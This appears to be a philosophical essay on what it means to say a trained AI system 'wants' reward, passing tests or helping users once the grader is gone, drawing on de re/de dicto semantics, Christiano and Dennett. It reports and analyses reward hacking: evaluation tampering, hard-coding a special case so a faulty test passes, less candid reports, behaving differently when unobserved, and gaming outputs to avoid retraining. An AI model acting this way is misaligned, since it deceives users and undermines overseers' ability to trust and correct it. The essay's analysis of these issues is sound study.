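# Ascribing goals to AI systems whose training target is missing in deployment

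## Systems trained on a target that is missing when they are used

A goal ascription is a statement that a system wants, seeks or is trying to bring about something, made to explain or predict what the system does. People ascribe goals to one another, to animals, to companies and now to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers train an AI system against a score that stands in for what they want from it. When customers later use the system, the score is usually gone, and in many cases so is the thing it measured. It is then unclear what it means to say that the system "wants" a high score, or wants the thing the score measured, and what would count as evidence for the claim.

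### How a coding assistant gets its score

A coding assistant is a convenient example because the parts of its score are easy to inspect. It consists of a large language model (a neural network that produces text) with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. Its developer wants it to repair software for paying customers, and to train it for that, the developer must give it a lot of practice and score its attempts.

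*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds language models at Alibaba, describes one way to set this up. The method starts from changes that programmers made to public software projects to fix reported bugs. A program splits each change into the repair and its accompanying tests, then returns the project to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken project and pass once the original repair goes in. The assistant gets the bug report and the broken project, and when it stops working, the tests run on its version of the project.

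A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish among successful attempts or among unsuccessful ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reward model, a second language model that reads the whole record of an attempt and estimates whether it resolved the issue. Its score *s* is the probability it gives to the answer YES divided by the sum of the probabilities it gives to YES and NO, so *s* lies between 0 and 1. The total for an attempt is 1 + *s* if the issue is resolved, −0.5 + *s* if the assistant never finishes, and *s* otherwise. With *s* = 0.8, a successful attempt receives 1.8 and a finished but unsuccessful one receives 0.8. Because *s* never exceeds 1, a success never receives less than a failure, and the reward model mostly ranks attempts within each group. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks checked by people, the assistant trained on this total solved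 54.8%, compared with 51.8% when trained with tests alone.

Suppose our assistant is trained with this score, and a customer then buys it and uses it without the training tests or the reward model.

Reward is the number an output receives during training, and the grader is whatever assigns that number. Here the grader is the tests and the reward model; elsewhere it is a human rater. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, sorts the sources of reward for software tasks into tool checks like compiling and testing, learned evaluators, and comparisons with a reference answer. The policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that maps observations to actions, and deployment is its use outside training and testing.

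In one common version of reinforcement learning, the policy makes several attempts at the same task and the grader gives each attempt a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the steps in better-than-average attempts become more probable and the steps in worse ones less probable. The reward is used to change the weights; the assistant does not receive it as a dog receives a biscuit, and in the usual set-up it is not among the policy's inputs.

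Tests and reward models are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the developers intend. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the everyday examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that no test covers. The Qwen Team call every such check "only a proxy for human intent", and they found tasks whose tests required a typing error in the output because the original programmers had made one. Their automated review of one model's attempts flagged overfitting to the visible tests in 30% of them and tampering with the evaluation machinery in about 8%. The attempts with tampering passed less often than the model's average (41% against 60%), perhaps because the model tampered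 on harder tasks. In about 4% of attempts the model retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those passed.

Human graders can also reward behavior that only looks correct. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recount an example in which people were training a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp to the raters, so they rewarded it.

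### The score in next-word prediction

The assistant first went through a stage of training with a different score. The network read a very large body of text and, at each position, gave a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The score is a loss, so lower is better, and it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next in the text. *next token prediction*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, gives a loss of about 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.605 for a probability of 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. For each prediction, the real next token is used only to calculate the loss, and a mask prevents the network from reading it.

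*Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a network writes new text. The network gives probabilities for the next token, a program draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Nobody can calculate a loss at this stage, because the text has no real continuation yet.

### Absent signals and absent referents

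Deployment can therefore remove the signal or the referent. The signal is absent when nobody computes the training score, and the referent is absent when the thing that score was about does not exist.

Robots in deployment often lack only the reward signal. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, mention robots that learn to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. Calculating their reward requires thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and other equipment that the robots do not need for the task itself. Engineers can remove this equipment after training because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses reward. The robot still folds shirts well or badly, even though the signal that measured this is gone.

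A network trained on next-word prediction has no actual next word to predict when it is deployed. If a customer asks it for a letter that nobody has written, there is no true letter for its output to match. The same holds for a rater's verdict. A person may have judged a reply in training, but in deployment usually no rater reads the reply, so there is no verdict on it.

A training signal can also remain available when the thing it predicts is missing. Shum and colleagues kept using their reward model after training to pick the best of 32 attempts at each task, which raised one model's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%. A reward model that predicts human ratings could likewise score replies that no human will ever rate.

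When a customer brings our coding assistant a new bug, often nobody has written the tests that would have come with its fix, and nothing computes a reward. If the customer's project contains older tests, part of what the training score was based on is still present.

Vamplew and Foale also describe an exception, which shows why the absence of reward does not directly disturb most systems. Some agents have several objectives and must balance them within a single run. For example, an agent might receive either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at its first step, with equal chance, and then choose which of the two to add. The designer cares only about the smaller of the two totals. If the agent can see its first reward, it always chooses the other one and gets 4. If it cannot, it has to guess, gets 0 half the time, and averages 2. Past reward is an input to this agent, so removing it changes what the agent does.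 The coding assistant has no such input, so if a customer's request were identical to a training task, it would respond with the same probabilities as in training. Deployment can therefore change its behavior only through something it observes or infers.

The line between training and deployment is not always sharp. Ngo and colleagues assume two separate phases for simplicity, but a developer may keep training a system on customers' work, in which case some of the training signal returns.

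### Five descriptions of one assistant

What does the assistant want when the customer uses it? People who know exactly how it was made could still offer any of these answers:

- It wants to help the user.
- It wants to pass tests.
- It wants reward, the number itself.
- It wants to produce whatever the training grader would have rewarded, whether or not a grader is running.
- It wants nothing, and runs habits that training strengthened.

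Kokotajlo (2025) gives a longer list in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*. It includes the goals in the developer's written instructions, distorted versions of those goals, and mixtures. A system with mixed goals might weigh two goals against each other everywhere, or pursue one in some circumstances and the other in the rest. Kokotajlo groups seeking reward with doing what would earn reward, but notes that they differ once training has ended, or when a system can edit the code that scores it. Others defend the answer about habits for particular behaviours. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of misaligned AI, treats writing the expected answer into the code to pass a faulty test as a rote pattern, distinct from seeking reward.

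We can't conclude that an assistant wants reward just because its developer trained it to get reward. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They split the shortfall into three errors. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are only a sample of the situations that matter, and the search for good weights stops early. None of these errors can be negative, so a single one above zero makes the assumption false, and in practice all three are above zero. An assistant trained on reward therefore can't be assumed to maximize it. The assistant may still want reward, since a chess player who wants to win also makes mistakes. Whether training tends to produce such a desire is a separate dispute.

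### One request

Suppose the customer writes: "The monthly report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. Please fix it, but leave the test files alone, another team owns them." The cause is one faulty date comparison. An old test in the project checks that the March report totals 412 orders. Somebody copied that number from the faulty report, and the true total is 431.

If this had been a training task, the developer would have made sure that a proper repair passes the tests. Correcting the comparison would then help the user, pass the tests, and very probably get a high score from the reward model and so collect the reward. A habit of finding the faulty line and editing it would lead to the same correction, so all five descriptions predict the same edit. Kokotajlo gives a small real example of such agreement. A network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always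 near the top right corner, so "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" led to equally good scores.

In the customer's project the proper repair makes the old test fail, and the predictions begin to part. An assistant that wants to help corrects the comparison, leaves the test failing, and tells the customer why. An assistant that wants to pass tests needs the March total to stay at 412, so it might add a special case for March. (This takes "tests" to cover the customer's old test as well as tests like those in training, an ambiguity that the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* reports makes precise.)

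An assistant that wants to produce what the grader would have rewarded is harder to predict, because we have to imagine the grader. Proper tests for this bug would have included the total of 431, so the assistant corrects the comparison. But the reward model reads the whole record, and a frank remark about a failing test might lower its estimate that the issue is resolved. The assistant might therefore write the same code as the helpful assistant but a less candid message.

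Redwood Research find "genuine ambiguity" about what an assistant that wants reward would do if reward does not appear in its picture of the situation, though they think it quite plausible that it would act as if it were in training. To see why, let *p* be the probability the assistant assigns to this being a training task, and let *R(a)* be the reward that action *a* would earn if it were. If no reward arrives otherwise, the expected reward of *a* is *p* × *R(a)*, so the same action has the highest expected reward for every *p* above zero. At *p* = 0 every action ties, and saying that the assistant wants reward no longer predicts what it will do. So as long as the assistant thinks it might be in training, it behaves like one that wants to produce what would have earned reward, at least where it cannot access the scoring code.

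The description in terms of habits depends on which habits training left. A habit of editing until the test run reports no failures would lead to the special case for March, just as a desire to pass tests would. The two might differ in a project with no tests, where an assistant that wants to pass tests might write some, while one with the habit might keep calling a test command that does not exist. Ngo and colleagues distinguish them by saying that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A habit can produce the same edits without any such prediction, so the edits alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

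### Why the choice of description matters

The descriptions often agree, but choosing between them matters because they call for different precautions. If the assistant wants to pass tests, the customer should write better tests. If it wants reward, convincing evidence that nobody is grading could change its behaviour, and good conduct under observation would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it acts out of habit, the customer should watch how it handles unfamiliar projects, and assurances about grading should make little difference, except through their wording. A long record of success on training tasks doesn't favour any of these precautions over the others, because each description predicted that record.

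Informed people disagree about which description fits. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that seeking reinforcement would feature prominently in the true account of an imagined future system's goals. He gave 50%, and they gave 5% and 20%. These estimates are guesses, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, but they vary widely for three people working from the same description of the system's training.

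The spread may come partly from the word "goal". Kokotajlo distinguishes the goals that a system represents internally and uses to evaluate its plans from the goals that best summarize its behaviour, and an assistant could have both kinds. One question is therefore what would make "it wants reward" or "it wants to pass the tests" true of a system when there is no reward and there are no tests. Another is what evidence from the system's training, behaviour or internal workings could show that one description is true and its rivals are false.

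## Two readings of a goal report: de re and de dicto

Suppose somebody reports that our coding assistant wants a high score from its grader, and the developer has since switched the grader off. The report might now be false, or it might be true but describe a want that nothing can satisfy, or it might be true and describe a want that the assistant can satisfy as easily as before. Which of these is right depends on how we read the report. Philosophers have studied the same ambiguity in reports about people, and they call the two readings *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Read *de re*, a report relates someone to a particular thing or property, however that person thinks of it. Read *de dicto*, it gives the description under which the person wants something, whether or not anything fits that description.

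### Lions, unicorns and sloops

Much of the literature starts from examples in Quine's (1956) *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. In one, somebody reports that Ernest, a sportsman in Africa, is hunting lions. This usually means he is looking for some lion or other, but it could mean he is after one particular lion, perhaps a stray from a circus. Likewise, "I want a sloop" (a type of sailing boat) may mean that there is a certain sloop I want, or that I want "mere relief from slooplessness".

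Logical notation makes the difference visible. The symbol ∃x means "there is something, call it x, such that", and ∧ means "and".

*De re*: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)

*De dicto*: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

In the *de re* formula, "there is" stands outside the wish, so whoever asserts it claims that a sloop exists and that the wish is about that sloop. In the *de dicto* formula, "there is" is part of what the person wishes for, so the formula does not imply that any sloop exists. Spanish marks the difference in the verb. Someone looking for a particular talking dog uses the indicative *habla*, while someone who would take any talking dog uses the subjunctive *hable*.

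One way to tell the readings apart is to check whether the report requires its object to exist. In Quine's example, Ctesias is hunting unicorns. The *de re* report is false because there is no unicorn that he is hunting, but the *de dicto* report can be true. The nonexistence of unicorns makes the difference easy to see but doesn't create it. Lions exist, but if Ernest is hunting lions and any lion would suit him, it would still be wrong to say that there is a lion he is hunting.

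Another test is whether we can swap terms that refer to the same thing. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he believes this man is a spy. He has also seen a gray-haired man at the beach, whom he knows as a respected citizen and does not suspect. Ralph doesn't realise that both are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. If we report *de dicto* that Ralph believes the man in the brown hat is a spy, we can't replace "the man in the brown hat" with "the man at the beach", because Ralph would deny the result. If we report *de re* that Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy, any phrase that refers to Ortcutt will do, since we use it only to pick out the man.

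This freedom makes *de re* reports less useful for predicting behavior. Ralph also believes of the man at the beach that he is not a spy, so by the same rule he believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Both *de re* reports are true. Quine denies that Ralph is contradicting himself, because it doesn't follow that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy. But somebody who knew only the two *de re* reports could not predict how Ralph will behave when he next meets Ortcutt at the beach, because that depends on how Ralph thinks of the man in front of him.

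Quine did not accept the simple *de re* formula. As Nelson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, the x in "Ralph believes that x is a spy" is supposed to stand for a man under no particular description, yet whether the phrase is true of Ortcutt seems to depend on how we describe him. Quine therefore used a three-place relation between a believer, an object and an attribute, as in "Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt". He took this to be a different sense of "believes". Cohen (2008) points out in course notes that, side by side, the two formulas seem to differ in where "there is" goes, with no need for a second sense of the verb. The simple formulas are good enough for sorting goal reports, whoever is right about their logic.

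### From a description to a particular thing

Philosophers call the step from a *de dicto* report to a *de re* one exportation, because it moves a term outside the scope of "believes" or "wants". Quine thought that the step is generally valid. Kaplan gives a counterexample in *Quantifying In*. Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them have the same height, so he believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is exactly one shortest spy, exportation implies that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, even though he has no particular person in mind.

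Kaplan allows the step only when Ralph's name for a person, which can be a description, *represents* that person to him. The name must denote the person, it must be a name *of* that person for Ralph, and it must be vivid enough. Kaplan explains the second condition with pictures. A photograph of one twin resembles the other twin just as well, but it is *of* the twin who stood in front of the camera, because what a picture is of depends on how it came about rather than how it looks. "The shortest spy" fails this second condition because, although it fits somebody, no meeting, rumour or document connects that person with Ralph's use of the phrase.

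Vividness concerns how full Ralph's conception of the person is. When Holmes examines a murder victim, he uses the phrase "the murderer" because of what the murderer did, and the phrase denotes that person. We would still not say that there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer, because that would lead us to expect an arrest.

With α for a name and R for the relation of representing, Kaplan's analysis is:

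Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if and only if ∃α (R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes "α is a spy").

The conditions apply differently to past and future things. A scholar may have a vivid name of Julius Caesar, who affected the scholar through a long chain of texts. The first child of the twenty-second century has not affected anyone, and Kaplan denies that we could acquire beliefs about that child by naming it "Newman 1".

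Latitudinarians reject these restrictions. They hold that any description exports as long as something fits it, so a *de re* attitude is a *de dicto* attitude whose description happens to fit something. On their view, Ralph does have a belief about the shortest spy. Nelson lists Chisholm, Sosa and Baker as defenders of this view and objects to it with two cases. Sally believes on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Brenda has watched from her hotel window as Bill enjoyed himself there. If Bill is the one person at Disneyland, the latitudinarian has to say that both women believe of Bill that he is happy, which seems to miss a difference between their states of mind. Kaplan later gave up his own account, but some philosophers still require a real connection with the object. Openshaw, in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*,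 argues that we can keep this requirement and still make sense of how people talk about attitudes.

This dispute affects how much we can learn from a *de re* report about an AI system. An assistant might want a high score from whatever grades its output. If a grader it has never encountered starts running, the latitudinarian would say that the assistant now wants a high score from that grader, although nothing in the assistant has changed. On Kaplan's conditions, the assistant doesn't want a high score from that grader, at least until information from the grader reaches it.

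### Four readings of one report

"The assistant wants a high score from its grader" can mean at least four things:

- **A past grader.** ∃g (g scored the assistant in training ∧ the assistant wants g to give this output a high score)
- **Whatever grades this output.** The assistant wants that ∃g (g grades this output ∧ g gives it a high score)
- **What would score well.** The assistant wants this output to be such that, if the training grader graded it, it would get a high score.
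- **The rewarded feature.** ∃F (F is the feature that the grader rewarded ∧ the assistant wants this output to have F)

Let the assistant be working on the customer's monthly report, with no grader running and the training grader deleted.

If the report is about a past grader, its truth depends partly on whether "there is" covers things that no longer exist. Lewis (1979) remarks in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that we often count only what exists now but can drop that restriction at will, as when we say that few of the great philosophers are alive. If we drop it here, the assistant can want a high score from a deleted reward model, much as a man can want the approval of his dead father. Kaplan's conditions are a bigger obstacle. The reward model helped shape the assistant's weights, but a causal role isn't enough to make something in the assistant a representation of that reward model.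 Kaplan adds that a picture's subject must serve as its object, since otherwise all of an artist's paintings would be pictures of the artist. An assistant that had read a detailed description of its reward model might qualify. Its want would go unsatisfied unless the developer had kept a copy of the reward model and ran it on the assistant's output.

An assistant can want a high score from whatever grades this output even if nothing does, just as Ctesias can hunt unicorns though there are none. But it can't get what it wants unless there is a grader, so it might try to produce one, for example by asking the customer for a rating. "Wants a high score from whatever grades this output" also has a weaker sense, in which the assistant wants that *if* anything grades this output, it gives a high score. In logic, a statement about everything that grades the output is true when nothing does, so the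 weaker want is satisfied as soon as grading stops. An assistant with that want has as much reason to avoid graders as to please them.

An assistant can want its output to be of a kind that would score well, and can satisfy that want, even if no grader exists. If the grader was a reward model, the score it would have given is as definite as the output any deleted program would have produced. If the grader was a human rater, the score may depend on which rater we imagine and how closely they read, so some outputs will have no clear score. The assistant still has to represent grading in some way, because its want is about what a grader would do.

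On the last reading, the assistant need not think of a grader at all. Suppose the grader rewarded attempts after which the test run showed no failures, and the assistant came to want test runs without failures. We then use the phrase "the feature that the grader rewarded" to identify what the assistant wants. The report stays true if we replace that phrase with "a test run without failures", as the *de re* reading requires. Training settled which feature this was, so deleting the grader afterwards doesn't change what the assistant wants, and the assistant can get it in any project that has tests. In practice, a grader rewards many features together, and it may be hard to say which of them the assistant wants.

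"The assistant wants to pass tests" is ambiguous in the same way. If the assistant wants to pass the particular tests used to score it in training, the customer's old test is irrelevant to that goal. If it wants to pass whatever tests the current project contains, it has a reason to add the special case for March.

Some of these reports can change from true to false without any change in the assistant. For instance, if a developer replaces one grader with another, a latitudinarian has to revise the report of which grader the assistant wants to please. Slater (1999), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, a paper that shares Lewis's title, quotes Lewis's remark that beliefs are "in the head", but beliefs *de re*, in general, are not. Evidence from inside the network therefore can never settle a *de re* report unless we also know what is or was outside it.

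### Changing what the assistant believes about its grader

As long as the assistant correctly believes that graders reward the feature, all four wants lead it to produce the same output. To distinguish a want for the feature from the wants that involve a grader, we need cases where the assistant doesn't believe that graders reward the feature.

Suppose the assistant must choose between an output with feature F, which the grader rewarded in training, and an output with a different feature G. Let *b* be the probability the assistant assigns to the grader rewarding F, and 1 − *b* the probability it assigns to the grader rewarding G instead. If the assistant wants a high score, F is worth *b* to it and G is worth 1 − *b*, so it chooses F when *b* is above one half and G when *b* is below one half. If the assistant wants F itself, F is worth 1 and G is worth 0 whatever *b* is, so it always chooses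 F. After ordinary training *b* is close to 1, and both assistants choose F. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing what the assistant believes is rewarded. If *b* is lowered to 0.1 and both outputs remain available, the assistant that wants a high score should switch to G, and the one that wants F should still choose F.

In the customer's project, for example, let F be a test run without failures and G a run in which the March test fails. Suppose a document in one version of the project describes a grader that marks down every failing test, while in the other it describes a grader that expects the March test to fail. An assistant that wants a high score adds the special case for March in the first version and leaves the test failing in the second. One that wants test runs without failures adds the special case in both. One that wants to help the customer leaves the test failing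 in both, unless it takes the documents as evidence of what the customer wants.

An assistant might keep choosing F because it didn't believe the new document, so the experimenter needs separate evidence that its belief changed, such as its predictions of the scores that various outputs would get. A switch to G would show that beliefs about the grader guide the choice, but not that the assistant wants the score for its own sake. An assistant that wants F might expect a low score to make the developer retrain it, and choose G now so that it can keep pursuing F later.

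Other changes distinguish between the wants that involve a grader. Being certain that nothing will grade the output (the earlier case of *p* = 0) matters to an assistant that wants a high score from whatever grades it, but not to one that wants to produce what would score well. If an old grader and a new one both run and disagree, an assistant that wants the old one's approval in particular will keep seeking it. Experiments have changed language models' beliefs about the grader to tell such wants apart.

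### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, uses the distinction to define alignment. He calls an AI A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and says that he intends this *de dicto*. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because A is trying to do what H wants, under that description, which makes the *de dicto* statement true. The *de re* statement is false, because the specific thing A is trying to do is buy apples, and H doesn't want that.

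Christiano defines alignment by the assistant's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. An aligned assistant can therefore misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. It would also have to decide whether to ask H about the fruit, weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano thinks a broader definition, or the *de re* reading, would also be defensible. He prefers the *de dicto* reading because the others include many more problems, which he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

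The test from the previous section also applies here. If A is told that H prefers oranges, it will change what it buys if it wants to do what H wants, but not if it simply wants apples. This responsiveness is an attraction of Christiano's definition, because new information can correct the errors of an assistant that meets it. But an assistant that wants a high score *de dicto* is just as responsive to information about its grader, so responsiveness is a good sign only if we know whose wishes the assistant is responding to.

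A commenter on the post objected that H might be wrong about his own values and want something harmful. A system that tried to do it would be aligned by Christiano's definition, but not by an older one on which an aligned system "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano answered that he uses "want" to mean an idealization that is hard to define. The commenter replied that both "want" and "values" ordinarily mean what someone currently thinks they want, so readers will keep misunderstanding unless Christiano adds an adjective. The commenter also thought "reliably" suggests a *de re* reading, since most people would say the assistant who brings oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than the one who brings apples.

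They also disagreed about the word "alignment". The commenter worried that people who take the word in its broader sense will hear of progress on alignment and think the whole problem of making AI beneficial is easier than anyone claims. Christiano replied that most existing uses of the word fit the narrower problem, but he was willing to write "*de dicto* value alignment" where precision matters. The objection about mistaken values is more serious than this dispute over labels, because it shows that a *de dicto* definition is only as clear as the description inside it. Christiano himself calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying".

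### Wants about oneself

The phrases "its grader" and "this output" add a further complication because both refer back to the assistant. Lewis argues that some attitudes are about oneself in a way that no proposition about the world captures. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is standing in.

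Lewis's own example is more extreme. Two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. They lack some knowledge even though there is no proposition left for them to learn. Lewis calls attitudes of this kind *de se* ("of oneself") and treats them as ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He thinks the same account covers *de dicto* belief, because to believe a proposition is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it is true.

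Copies of an AI system could be in the gods' position. Suppose one copy of our assistant is in training while another works for the customer, and both have read a complete record of what each copy is doing. Each may still not know which copy it is. If each wants a high score for *itself*, its behaviour depends on where it thinks it is, and it can't learn where it is from more documentation about the two copies. The assistant's expected reward depended on the probability *p* that this is a training task, so *p* is a *de se* belief. Lingens can eventually find out where he is by combining what he has read with what he sees around him, and an assistant can likewise combine what it knows about training with the details of the request.

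Self-reference also raises a worry about AI systems that learn what to want from people. A person who wants a cookie wants to have it himself, so a system that copied the desire in its first-person form would want the cookie for itself. The worry is greater for more general desires. People care a great deal about people, and a system could interpret this as concern for humans in particular (*de re*), for whatever meets some condition that humans happen to meet (*de dicto*), or for one's own kind (*de se*). On the *de re* interpretation, it looks like a coincidence that humans, out of all species, picked humans to care about. So, the argument goes, a system should favour the *de se* interpretation, and a system that adopted the desire in this form would care about AIs. The *de dicto* interpretation is also risky, since AIs might meet the condition better than people do.

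One reply is based on how inverse reinforcement learning works. A system using this method has a model of the world and of what a person can do in it, assumes that the person acts more or less rationally, and infers which desires would explain the person's actions. If it watches a certain human trying to get a cookie, it represents the desire as "this human gets a cookie". It would not arrive at "I get a cookie" unless somebody deliberately built it to. The reply's author grants that more abstract versions of "learn human values and then want that" might be at risk.

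The reply seems right about the cookie, because the learner keeps the person's desire in its model of the person. The argument's proponent answered that we often want an AI to act as a person would, and that a system can't help intelligently unless it knows *why* the person wants the cookie. An AI meant to share someone's concern for others can't just want that person to stay concerned. The danger therefore depends on whether the method attributes desires to people or reproduces them in the system. Training a network to continue people's first-person writing looks more like reproduction, although a network can produce sentences with "I" in them without wanting anything.

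### What the grammar of a report cannot establish

A *de dicto* report implies that whoever it is about has a particular description in mind. This is usually safe with people, since someone who wants a sloop can generally tell us so. But Quine noticed that the words are still the reporter's. He says we may treat a mouse's fear of a cat as a relation between the mouse and an English sentence, although the mouse knows no English. He finds this unnatural but not wrong, rather like calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. He also concedes that it is "a vague and obscure affair" to say who really believes or wishes something and who doesn't quite.

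The sentence "The assistant wants something to grade this output highly" is therefore grammatical whichever assistant it describes. So is "The thermostat wants the room to be at a temperature its inspectors would approve", but this is false as a *de dicto* report because nothing in the thermostat represents inspectors. The grammar doesn't show whether such a report is true. Christiano has the same difficulty with his definition. He says that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and that if an assistant can't recognise H, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with H. He also warns against simply inferring a system's incentives from the objective that training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are therefore incentivized to maximize it.

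The test that changes beliefs about the grader helps, but it assumes that the assistant has such beliefs. If training often showed the assistant a sentence of the form "the grader rewards X" and then rewarded it for doing X, it might have picked up a habit of doing whatever such a sentence mentions. It would then switch from F to G when the document changed, as if it wanted a high score. An experimenter could check by giving the same information in other forms, such as a table of old scores or the grader's source code. If the assistant's behaviour still follows the grader's preferences in each case, a habit tied to one wording can't explain it.

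We can also define a goal by an agent's choices, without mentioning representation. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about what reinforcement learning does to a policy, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably makes certain choices, such as choosing reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. The definition works well when both options are available, but in deployment the reward signal is absent, so no option brings reward and the agent never faces such a choice. To predict what it does there, we need to know more about what produced its earlier choices.

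All four readings may also be more precise than the assistant's own state. Lewis points out that "I want a cat" leaves open whether I want to own a cat or to enjoy the company of one. Most likely I want one of these and the report is underspecified, which is different from having an unspecific want that either would satisfy. "The assistant wants a high score" could be underspecified in the same way, because we haven't said which of the four wants it has. But if the score and the feature went together throughout training, nothing in training forced the assistant to distinguish them. Its internal state may not distinguish them either, in which case choosing one of the four readings adds a detail that the state lacks.

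When the thing a goal refers to is absent, the system's surroundings can't determine which goal it has. Quine observes that someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, even though both classes are empty and therefore identical. Likewise, wanting a high score from a reward model differs from wanting a human rater's approval, even if neither the model nor the rater will ever evaluate the customer's monthly report. Nothing in the customer's project distinguishes the two wants, so the difference must lie in the assistant's internal states, its history, or what it would do in other circumstances.

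## Philosophical accounts of what a goal is about

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's internal states, its history or its behaviour determines what its goal is about. To compare their views, suppose researchers find a pattern of activity, T, in our coding assistant's network. T is strong when the assistant considers an edit after which the test run would show no failures, and the stronger T is, the more likely the assistant is to make that edit. In the customer's project, T leads it to add the special case for March. T plays roughly the role of a goal, but the goal could be to get reward, to get test runs without failures, or to repair the software. T could also be one step in a habit and not be about anything.

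### A coin detector in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) starts with the "two-bitser", the part of an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a physical state, Q, and we might say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. But nothing in the mechanism makes them mistakes, because the device responds to weight, thickness, diameter and material, and a slug with the right properties sets it off as reliably as a quarter does. It is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because the people who design, own and use it want it to detect quarters.

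Now somebody ships the device to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two apart. When customers put in quarter-balboas, the device goes into the same physical state as before. But its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, so a US quarter would count as a slug.

According to Dennett, what the device's state meant when the first quarter-balboa went in depends on how the device got to Panama. If the owner of the Panamanian drinks franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first acceptance was already correct. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance meant nothing, though later ones can mean something once somebody notices that the device is useful and starts using it. It makes no difference whether the device keeps a record of its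 past. Dennett imagines a counter that has reached 1,435,792 when the device leaves the United States and keeps counting in Panama.

Many philosophers accept all this about vending machines but deny that it applies to people. They hold that an artifact's states have only derived meaning, which comes from its makers and users, while human thoughts have original meaning. On this view, there is always a fact about what a person is thinking, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett replies by imagining that you want to be alive in the year 2401, so you build a robot to carry your hibernating body for four centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. You can't supervise it, so you design it to form subsidiary goals, some of which may work against you. If its goals have only derived meaning because you built it to serve you, he argues, then ours do too, since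 natural selection built us to preserve our genes. And no manual states what the products of natural selection are for. He concludes that where the evidence supports two interpretations equally well, no further fact makes one of them right.

Dennett's robot example is a good argument for treating people and machines alike, but we could also do that by granting determinate thoughts to both. His conclusion requires the stronger claim that only function and use could settle what a state means. His opponents reject this, partly because most of us feel sure we know what we mean by our own words.

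His conclusion is more plausible where nobody has had to draw the distinction. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas in the wider family that includes both. Dennett holds that until somebody teaches the tribe some chemistry, there is no fact about which of the two they mean. T could be in the same position if failure-free test runs and high scores always went together in training.

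### The intentional stance

Dennett still thinks we should talk about goals, and he recommends doing so by taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it. We work out what the system should believe, given what it can observe, and what it should want, given its situation, and then predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. The strategy is useful because it doesn't require us to know the mechanism. For example, we can recognise a coin detector long before we know how it detects coins. Even when we know the mechanism, a purely physical description would be cumbersome and would miss a pattern that lets us predict new cases.

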